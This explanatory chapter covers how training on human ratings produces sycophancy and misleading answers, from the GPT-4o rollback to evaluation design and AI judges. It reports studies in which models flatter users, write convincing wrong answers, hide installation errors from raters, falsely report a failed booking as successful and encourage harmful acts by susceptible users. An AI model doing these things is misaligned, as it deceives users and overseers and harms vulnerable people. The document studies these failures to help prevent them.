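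The testers were uneasy about the new model, but the numbers were favourable, and OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. The company later described the launch as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

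This account establishes what happened, but not exactly why. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' clicks had probably made the shift larger. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither statement reports training the same model without the thumbs reward, an experiment that would settle the matter.

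The explanation is plausible, as some invented scores show. Suppose the main reward gives a correction 1.0 and a flattering answer 0.7, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.4 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward counts half as much as the main one, the correction scores higher overall, 1.2 to 1.1. If they count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1.4, even though the main reward hasn't changed.

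OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured much the same kind of approval that OpenAI had just trained the model to get.

### What flattery does to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied social sycophancy in 11 models. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models affirmed the posters' actions 51% of the time on average.

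The team then had 800 people in the United States discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In two further experiments, 1,605 people read replies about imaginary conflicts. Neither making the replies sound less human nor telling people that an AI had written them significantly reduced the effect on their judgement.

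These experiments had no neutral chatbot and no group that used no chatbot at all, so they cannot show whether flattery made people more stubborn or disapproval made them more conciliatory. Some participants may also have been right about their real conflicts. The result on ratings matters more for training, because if people score endorsing answers higher, a developer who trains on their scores will tend to get a model that endorses users more.

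Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a group without a chatbot, and their results were more reassuring. Their 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Each person said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. It gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they consulted the chatbot than if they decided alone. Of 249 researchers who made a prediction about the result, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

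This is probably because even a biased adviser provides information. On questions with right answers, the chatbot made people slightly more accurate. A version told to be more sycophantic reduced disagreement between people by less, but did not increase it compared with deciding alone. The two studies are compatible, because advice can help on average and still help less when the adviser flatters. People may also find it easier to discount flattery about an investment than about a quarrel with a friend.

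Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests a limit to how much flattery people want. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar limit with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They used system prompts to create three versions of the model and compared them with the normal one. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, a version told to put accuracy first ended up right 81.9% of the time, the normal version 59.6% and a strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Yet people who discussed policy questions with the accuracy-first version found it less respectful than the normal one and were less satisfied, giving it an average of 3.76 out of 5 compared with 4.41. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the normal one.

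The accurate version may have lost points for its manner rather than for disagreeing, since the prompts changed both. Training on users' ratings may not make a model flatter more than it already does, but users can give it lower ratings when developers try to make it flatter less. For example, in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving technical problems, one participant ignored a chatbot's correction, left its suggested fixes out of the code and later gave it a low score for reliability, still convinced that the chatbot was wrong.

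The novices in that study largely failed to notice whether their chatbot was sycophantic. People do much better when researchers ask about sycophancy directly. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants clearly distinguished more sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones, especially by their uncritical agreement. A developer could ask raters a similar question instead of relying on an overall preference, but some users would object to a less sycophantic model. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern in about 9% of users' discussions of ChatGPT's flattery, but other users valued the model as a source of therapeutic support.

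### Sycophancy in current models

Published rates of unwarranted agreement vary widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite it. The models agreed inappropriately in 0.18% to 47.88% of cases, with some Claude models near the low end. An automatic grader judged the responses, and it matched the majority verdict of human graders on 92% of a test sample.

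The rate of inappropriate agreement also depends on what the model has been told about the user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message increased it in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for the much older GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Models also gave way more often to users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, 34.2% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the most open users. A test without personal details can therefore underestimate sycophancy in a product that remembers its users.

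The newest models in that study were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also showed some sycophancy in the FIGS test described earlier. Sycophancy shows little sign of rising or falling overall. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

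### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to subtract something from the reward when the model agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty on agreement, λ, that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Agreement is 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it does not. In the worked example, λ equals the reward gap of 0.41 points and keeps the rate of agreement at its original 20%. Reducing agreement below 20% would take a larger penalty. They proved that their correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test the correction. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

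Penalising a model for endorsing false beliefs requires a program that can detect both the false belief and the endorsement. If the program misses subtle endorsements, the model may learn to agree subtly. If it mistakes true beliefs for false ones, the model may learn to contradict users who are right, much as the models in FIGS withheld deserved support when prompted to put accuracy first.

Changing the raters might remove some of the bias from the ratings. People who write a prompt and then judge the answers may favour those that match their own misconceptions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings from independent people would produce less sycophantic models, but they did not test this. But independent raters can share the user's misconception, and the crowdworkers in Sharma's study sometimes chose a persuasive falsehood even though the misconception was not their own. Giving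 raters time and sources to check the claim would address that problem more directly.

Developers can also write synthetic training examples in which the user's opinion is unrelated to the right answer. A user might endorse a true statement in one example and reject it in the next, while the model's answer stays the same. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google reported in 2023 that a short round of fine-tuning on such data reduced sycophancy. The method suits claims with known answers but is harder to apply to a quarrel between friends, where the right response depends on details that only one side has described.

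With AI feedback, a developer can write a rule that accuracy comes before agreement. Sharma and colleagues tested a simple version by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation before the reward model scored it. The reward model then selected less sycophantic answers.

Rules can also introduce sycophancy by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each quality, the researchers trained a small Llama model on the criteria and another on an opposite set that played the quality down. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original criteria and 36.9% with the opposite ones.

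The difference is modest, and the team deliberately picked qualities likely to cause trouble. With 20 qualities chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. But it appeared for all 20 of the deliberately picked qualities and was still growing when training ended after 1,000 steps. Developers should therefore check, before training on any criteria, how those criteria score a polite correction against a warm endorsement when the user is wrong.

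## Wrong answers that convince raters

A sycophantic answer wins approval by agreeing with the user. A wrong answer can also win approval because its mistake is hard to find, even when the rater has no opinion on the matter and is trying hard to judge it correctly. Training on ratings may then make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

### Correctness, approval and predicted approval

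Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | Who or what supplies it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A known solution, or experts with unlimited time | Costs too much to measure for most answers |
| Approval | A rater with a few minutes | Misses subtle mistakes |
| Predicted approval | The reward model | Inherits the raters' blind spots and adds errors of its own |

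Reinforcement learning raises predicted approval, and the developer hopes that raters' actual approval and the correctness of the answers will rise with it. In ordinary over-optimisation, predicted approval rises while the answers get visibly worse, so people who read them can catch the problem. When wrong answers convince raters, actual approval rises too, but correctness does not improve.

Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and raters approve 70% of the right ones. They approve 40% of wrong answers with weak arguments, but 65% of wrong answers that cite an invented statistic. If all the wrong answers have weak arguments, overall approval is 55%. If training teaches the model to add an invented statistic to each wrong answer, approval rises to 67.5%, although the model is still right only half the time. A reward model trained on these raters' judgements would give higher scores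 to the answers with invented statistics, because it learned from the raters' mistakes.

### An experiment with timed raters

Wen and colleagues tested this with two tasks that have known answers. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the second, from the APPS dataset, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, which had 34 on average.

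The team fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on example answers, then trained them with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

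The raters were 35 native English speakers from Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge each program. They could consult the passage and run the program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging. Each version answered 250 questions per task.

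| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up doing worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes after the training, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. They also didn't try less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

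The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was often irrelevant, and the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more plausible. The trained coding model wrote programs with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading them and relied on a few tests. One of these programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The original model's program for the same problem was easier to read and passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but it failed the rater's first test.

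As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled raters much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### Could the models have learned to be right?

A year after the study, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that its training gave the reading model almost no chance to improve. They found that the published code cut each passage to about 480 tokens before giving it to the model. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded good.

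A model in that position can earn more reward only by writing more convincing arguments. When the critics repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

They then gave both the model and the Chatbot Arena reward model the whole passage. They also switched to a newer Llama model that could read longer texts and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

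The missing text explains only part of the original result, but the critics treat it as the whole explanation. When they removed the text again and kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but the slight fall in accuracy must also have depended on the original model or prompts.

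Wen's team replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They wrote that many companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories also shorten their training texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They said the flawed rewards were a deliberate part of the design, but that they had not intended the model to deceive people.

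The defence is only partly convincing. Raters do often skip the source, but the raters in this study were given it. The paper also presents its training as standard practice. An appendix table omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but a reader could easily miss the significance because the table omits it from the policy's inputs too.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so its finding that people accepted more of these models' wrong answers after training still stands. The study shows what can happen when neither the model nor its reward has access to the truth, but it is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes a model misleading when the model could learn the right answer.

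The programming result is less vulnerable to criticism because the model received most of the problem descriptions in full and the reward depended on whether the program worked. But roughly a third of the descriptions were cut short, and a 384-token limit on the model's output may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics did not rerun this experiment with those faults corrected.

### Why confident answers seem more accurate

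Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that a confident tone helps a wrong answer get past a rater, even without an elaborate argument. They told several models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers then marked errors without seeing these instructions, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error.

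Crowdworkers generally missed factual errors, more of them in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' checks were not neutral, since they knew what they were looking for, but this alone seems unlikely to explain why their ranking was the reverse of the crowdworkers'.

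Other people scored the same answers for overall quality. These scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, which could mean that confidence impresses people or that good answers tend to be confident. In a separate set of answers, factual errors lowered the quality score much less than refusals did. A developer who trains on such scores would therefore penalise an honest refusal more than a confident mistake.

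Asking raters about accuracy separately does not fully solve this. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different prompt. The answer was irrelevant but no less true, and raters were told to judge truth regardless of the request. They still marked it as less factual. Once people decide an answer is bad, they seem to find more kinds of fault with it, and a good first impression probably leads them to find fewer.

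There is weaker evidence that training on preferences makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model even when people rated the two equal in quality. The models differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. It does show that a less assertive answer can be just as good.

### When raters see only part of the work

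With enough time, raters could have found the errors described so far. But when a model searches the web or runs commands, raters may never see the evidence of its errors. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF teaches a model in this situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

In one of their examples, an AI agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The rater sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, in which case the log records any failure, or it can add a command that hides error messages. The agent earns 1 point for installing the driver and 10 more for installing CUDA. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails, and 1 more if it hides the failure. The CUDA installation succeeds half the time.

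If the agent logs everything, it earns 11 points when it succeeds and −4 when it fails, an average of 3.5. If it hides errors, it earns 11 or −5, an average of 3.0, so honest logging is better.

After a hidden failure, the rater sees a log that shows the driver and nothing about CUDA. The rater thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried to install CUDA, which would be worth 1 point, and that it hid a failure, which would be worth −5, for an average of −2.

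| | True average | Average as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Log everything | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hide errors | 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors, even though the rater dislikes hidden errors and suspects the agent may be hiding one. The rater's suspicion prevents this only if they think a log with no error messages means a hidden failure more than 83% of the time.

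A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver and earn 1 point. A rater who is 90% sure that the agent hid a failure whenever the log doesn't mention CUDA would value that log at −4.4. The agent gets a better rating if it wastes effort on attempting the installation openly, which is worth only −2.5 on average, to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

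Lang and colleagues proved that an agent can go wrong in only two ways in their setting. If the behaviour that looks best to raters is not the best, the agent must be making them overrate it more than they would overrate the best behaviour, or giving up real value so that they underrate it less than they would the best behaviour. The result assumes unlimited ratings and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model, and it also covers DPO.

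One remedy is to tell the training program what the rater could see. This led to the best behaviour in three of four small simulations, while ordinary RLHF did so in none. It failed in the CUDA example above, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden a failure. The method also requires knowing exactly what the rater believes, which no developer does. Showing raters the commands and their output is more practical, though on a long task the log becomes too long to check.

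### Training on feedback from susceptible users

Unlike paid raters, users who click thumbs-up have no instructions and no reason to look for mistakes, and the model often has information about them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They used KTO, the method described earlier, and repeated it as the model changed.

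In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved of answers that encouraged it. The model had started with safety training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging them.

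The researchers then made only some of the users in the second setting susceptible. Each conversation included a description of the user, which for susceptible users suggested that they depended on the chatbot or were easily persuaded. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the others suitable advice. A model that encouraged everyone would lose more approval from the 98% than it gained from the 2%, but one that can tell the two groups apart can gain approval from the susceptible users without losing any from the rest.

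This makes the behaviour hard to find. The 2% model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful advice.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data to the training improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when 75% of the data was safety data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model trained on the filtered conversations learned to stop lying and instead discourage users from booking, for example by questioning whether the weather was right for a trip. The filter was less likely to flag this as harmful.

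The users in this study were not real, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. Susceptible users consistently rewarded harmful advice, which real people may do less reliably. The study therefore shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit a small group of users, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The GPT-4o update described earlier is a real case of a model behaving badly after training on users' clicks, but OpenAI reported that the model flattered users in general, not that it targeted particular people.

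Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Training on users' feedback removes that protection, especially if the model retains information about its users.

### Helping raters find mistakes

The simplest way to help raters is to give them more time. Reading a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, so raters could only partly check answers within Wen and colleagues' three-minute limit. The people who established the correct answers had no time limit. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the time, so their study cannot show how much of the effect a longer limit would remove.

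Specialists miss errors too. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of computer code, partly on programs in which people had deliberately planted bugs. It caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a rater to reject a correct program. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

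In an earlier OpenAI project, William Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that raters noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they read a model's critiques. When people had written summaries to be deliberately misleading, the critiques raised the share of raters who found the intended flaw from 27% to 45%, so most still missed it. Larger models wrote more useful critiques, but the team's measurements suggested that models may also be able to detect flaws that their critiques leave out.

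Raters who read a single critique see only one side, as Wen's raters did. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with QuALITY questions and judges who could not read the passage. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could quote the passage, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so judges had some protection from invented evidence. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had found that short debates with human-written arguments did not help people answer such questions.

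In fact-checking, a wrong explanation from an assistant can be worse than no explanation. Chenglei Si and colleagues compared language models with search results in a 2023 experiment with 80 crowdworkers. People worked faster with a model's explanations than with search results, and about as accurately, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. They did this less when the model argued both sides, but they still weren't significantly more accurate than with search results.

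In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind let an AI rater decide the cases where it was confident and gave the rest to people. This was more accurate than using either alone. An assistant improved people's accuracy further, but they deferred to it too often when it showed them its verdicts, explanations and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed them search results and evidence.

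Human raters who defer to an AI rater may add nothing to its accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI rater is confident about 70 of 100 claims and right on 95% of those, but right on only 60% of the 30 difficult claims that remain. People are right on 75% of the difficult claims. The AI alone gets 84.5 claims right on average, and having people judge the difficult ones raises the total to 89. If people see the AI's verdicts on those claims and copy them, the total falls back to 84.5, and the developer gains nothing from paying for 30 human judgements.

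A developer can check for this by attaching wrong critiques to some of the audit items with known answers described earlier. If raters record a first verdict before they see the assistant's view, the developer can tell whether the assistant corrected their mistakes or introduced new ones.

### What carries over to the models of 2026

Most of the experiments on misleading answers used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion. All of these models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current models mislead people.

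Greater ability could reduce the problem or make it worse. A model that can work out the right answer is less likely to argue for a wrong one, as the jump to 72% accuracy in the critics' experiment suggests. Automatic checks also help, though a program that runs too few tests can accept wrong answers, as Wen's students did. But the mistakes that remain in a strong model's work are likely to be harder for people to find, and an agent that works for hours does much more that the rater doesn't see than one that writes a paragraph.

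Lang's result generalizes best because it depends only on a difference between what happened and what the rater believes happened, not on the model's size.

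## Testing the tuned model

A model trained on ratings should score well with similar raters, so a good score from them is weak evidence that it has the traits the developer wanted. For example, the sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's trial with users. New raters may share the earlier raters' misconceptions, so developers should test each trait against evidence other than ratings, such as known answers or logs of what the model did.

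### A test for each trait

| Trait | Measure | Who or what judges | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Win rate against the previous model; share of tasks that succeed | New raters who don't know which model wrote which answer; programs that run the code | Advice that reads well but fails later |
| Politeness | Share of replies that are rude, cold or gushing, including corrections and refusals | People who share the users' language and customs | Courtesy that blurs a correction |
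| Safety | Share of dangerous requests that get harmful help | Specialists, or an AI judge checked against them | Attacks that nobody thought to try |
| Over-refusal | Share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that get a full answer | People who read the whole answer | Needless refusals on subjects outside the test |
| Factuality | Right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", counted separately; coverage in long answers | Known solutions; specialists for a sample | Mistakes in the reference sources |
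| Sycophancy | How often the answer changes when the user states an opinion, right or wrong | A program that compares both answers with the known one | Flattery about personal matters |
| Honesty about its own work | Mismatches between the model's report and the log | A program or specialist with the full log | Deception that appears only outside tests |

Helpfulness is a partial exception to the rule because it depends partly on what people prefer. Human comparisons are still useful for testing it, but the developer should also check whether the answers work, for example by having someone follow the model's instructions.

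The developer should run every test on both the tuned model and the model it started from, even if the training targeted only one trait. Training for warmth, for instance, may raise the rate of factual errors. Setting the pass marks before anyone sees the results also helps, because nobody then has a reason to excuse a failure. An AI judge that supplied the reward in training should not also grade the finished model.

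### How many comparisons a win rate needs

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the new model's answer. If the two models are equally good, the win rate should be 50%, but chance moves it up or down. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is about 0.5/√n for n independent comparisons.

By the usual standard, a developer treats a difference as real if the win rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To have a 90% chance of getting such a result, the true win rate must be a further 1.28 standard errors away. If d is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, then:

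d = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n

n = 2.63/d²

For a true win rate of 52%, d is 0.02 and n is 2.63/0.0004, or 6,575.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 6,575 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 70% | 66 |

A developer who accepts a 50% chance of missing the difference can leave out the 1.28, and then needs only 2,401 comparisons for a 52% win rate and 96 for 60%. With the 1.28 included, detecting a 60% win rate takes 263 judgements, or about 350 if a quarter of them are ties and the developer discards those.

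Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied this formula to votes from Chatbot Arena. Of 34 pairs of models that each had at least 200 votes, excluding ties, six had win rates within 10 points of 50%. The median distance from 50% among those six was 7.2 points. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 506 votes, slightly more than Lee considers typical for the site. An inconclusive result therefore does not show that two models are equally good, because the test may have been too small.

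Most of the 34 pairs were easy to separate, with a median distance of 32 points, for which 26 votes are enough. But pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes, and the site compares models from different companies, which probably differ more than two successive versions of the same model.

Lee also proved that if all kinds of prompt are about equally informative, no method of dividing the votes among them helps much. The study instead recommends a fixed set of prompts, such as MT-Bench, on the grounds that preferences vary less from prompt to prompt and differences are easier to detect. The evidence for this is mixed. For pairs of models that appeared in both collections, the variation between prompts was about 1.5 times as large in Chatbot Arena as in MT-Bench. But the median distance from 50% was slightly smaller on MT-Bench, at 28.5 points, and that figure comes from only 15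 pairs.

Another recommendation is to run a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons and put its win rate into the sample size formula. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 gives a full test of about 731 comparisons. However, a pilot that small has a margin of error of 14 points either way, so the true win rate could be 52% or 65%. It is safer to decide first how large an improvement would matter and calculate the number of comparisons from that.

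### What users expect of a model

The formula accounts only for chance. More comparisons do not help if something other than the answers, such as a model's reputation, is influencing the judges. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, randomly assigned 162 people to one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Each person first saw a page with a model's name, release year and capability scores. The page described the model they would use for a third of the people, a stronger one for another third and a weaker one for the rest. They then worked with their assigned model on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms.

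Before starting the tasks, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a weaker one. On a five-point scale of usefulness and ease of use, the averages were 4.21 and 3.96. The gaps were smaller after the three tasks but did not disappear. The description of the model had no significant effect on the quality of the work, as graded by GPT-5, but the model's real capability did.

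The researchers then examined what predicted the change in each person's ratings of usefulness and intelligence. The quality of the work had almost no relationship with the change, with standardised coefficients of −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence, neither significant. Whether the model had met the person's expectations had coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50, respectively.

These last figures are weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. People who say that a model met their expectations are partly judging its performance, so the two explanations overlap. The quality scores were also imprecise, which can hide a real relationship. GPT-5's grades had a correlation of only 0.30 with those of human graders, about the same as the correlation between human graders. The effect of the description is more convincing because the researchers assigned it at random.

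Everyone in the study used one model and thought they knew its name, as users of a commercial product do. The result therefore applies most directly to thumbs-up clicks and satisfaction surveys, and less to comparisons between unnamed models. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring users' expectations and adjusting for them. They warn that hiding the name may not be enough if users can recognise a model from its style.

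### AI judges as substitutes for people

Large tests with people are expensive. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators earned $25 an hour on average and spent about 12 minutes on each pair of answers, or $5 a pair. At that price, telling a 52% win rate from 50% would cost about $33,000. These annotators did more work than most, because they wrote a reason for each of five verdicts. Still, the cost explains why developers often use AI judges.

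PRIMEAPE tests how well AI judges match people. It has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a person chose the better answer or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Mikhailov and colleagues gave the same pairs to 12 AI judges. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human verdict 68.8% of the time. It was the only judge to beat a simple rule, always giving the most common human verdict for each language and criterion, which would have matched 66.0% of the time. The judges did poorly against this rule partly because people often chose a tie, including in 94.6% of safety verdicts, while the judges tended to pick a winner. On a measure that gives equal weight to each of the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie), nine of the judges beat the rule, so they did detect some real differences.

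The best judge also depended on the task. Gemini led in 12 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion, and eight other judges led in the rest. When the researchers tried three versions of the instructions, the same judge came first under all three in only 4 of the 35 combinations. Some of this variation is probably chance, because the languages other than English have only 86 to 200 pairs each. Still, a developer can't safely use average scores to choose a judge for a specific task, such as rating truthfulness in Hindi.

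Using several judges did not solve the problem. The five best judges agreed with one another more than with people, and in 8.9% of cases all five agreed on a verdict and the person disagreed. Their majority vote did slightly worse than Gemini alone. Asking judges to explain their verdicts did not reliably help either. When a verdict was wrong, readers could usually still tell from the explanation which answer the judge had chosen, so an explanation that fits the verdict does not show that the verdict is right.

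On average, the judges kept only 65% of their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. They chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. In nine of 12 pairings of a judge with a model from the same company, the judge also favoured that model's answers, by 5 to 11 points.

In PRIMEAPE, one person judged each pair and a second person reviewed the verdict, so the data does not show how often two people would have agreed independently. Some of the model judges' apparent errors may be ordinary differences of opinion. Newer models have replaced the judges it tested, so the exact scores matter less than the need to check a judge on each trait.

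Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, help explain why AI judges disagree. They had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. Even when two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. The judges often found the same differences between answers but weighted them differently. For example, one judge gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and another gave more weight to empathy.

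The 85.9% agreement rate excludes two judges who were severely biased towards one answer position, as well as any attribute verdict that changed when the answers swapped places. It also obscures weaker agreement on factuality. When judges preferred different answers, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for which was more harmful, so they can differ about the facts as well as about priorities.

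If a judge weighs attributes badly, a developer can set the weights directly. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's verdicts on individual attributes and learned the weights from existing preference labels. This raised average agreement with held-out labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. On the three datasets where the team varied the number of labels, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256. But many of the labels were human or AI preferences, so matching them more closely makes a judge more representative of the group whose preferences it matches without making it more accurate about facts.

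AI judges are most useful for screening many versions of a model cheaply. Before relying on one, the developer should compare its verdicts with those of people or specialists on each trait and in each language. If they agree on 70% of 200 verdicts, that figure has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The developer should also show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and avoid a judge related to either model being compared.

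### Deciding whether to release

Even with test scores, someone has to decide whether a model is good enough. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, after the expert testing and user trial described earlier, poor results on its safety tests could block a launch, but those tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI later promised to let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality block a launch, even where it had no precise measure of them. It also planned to let some users volunteer to test models early.

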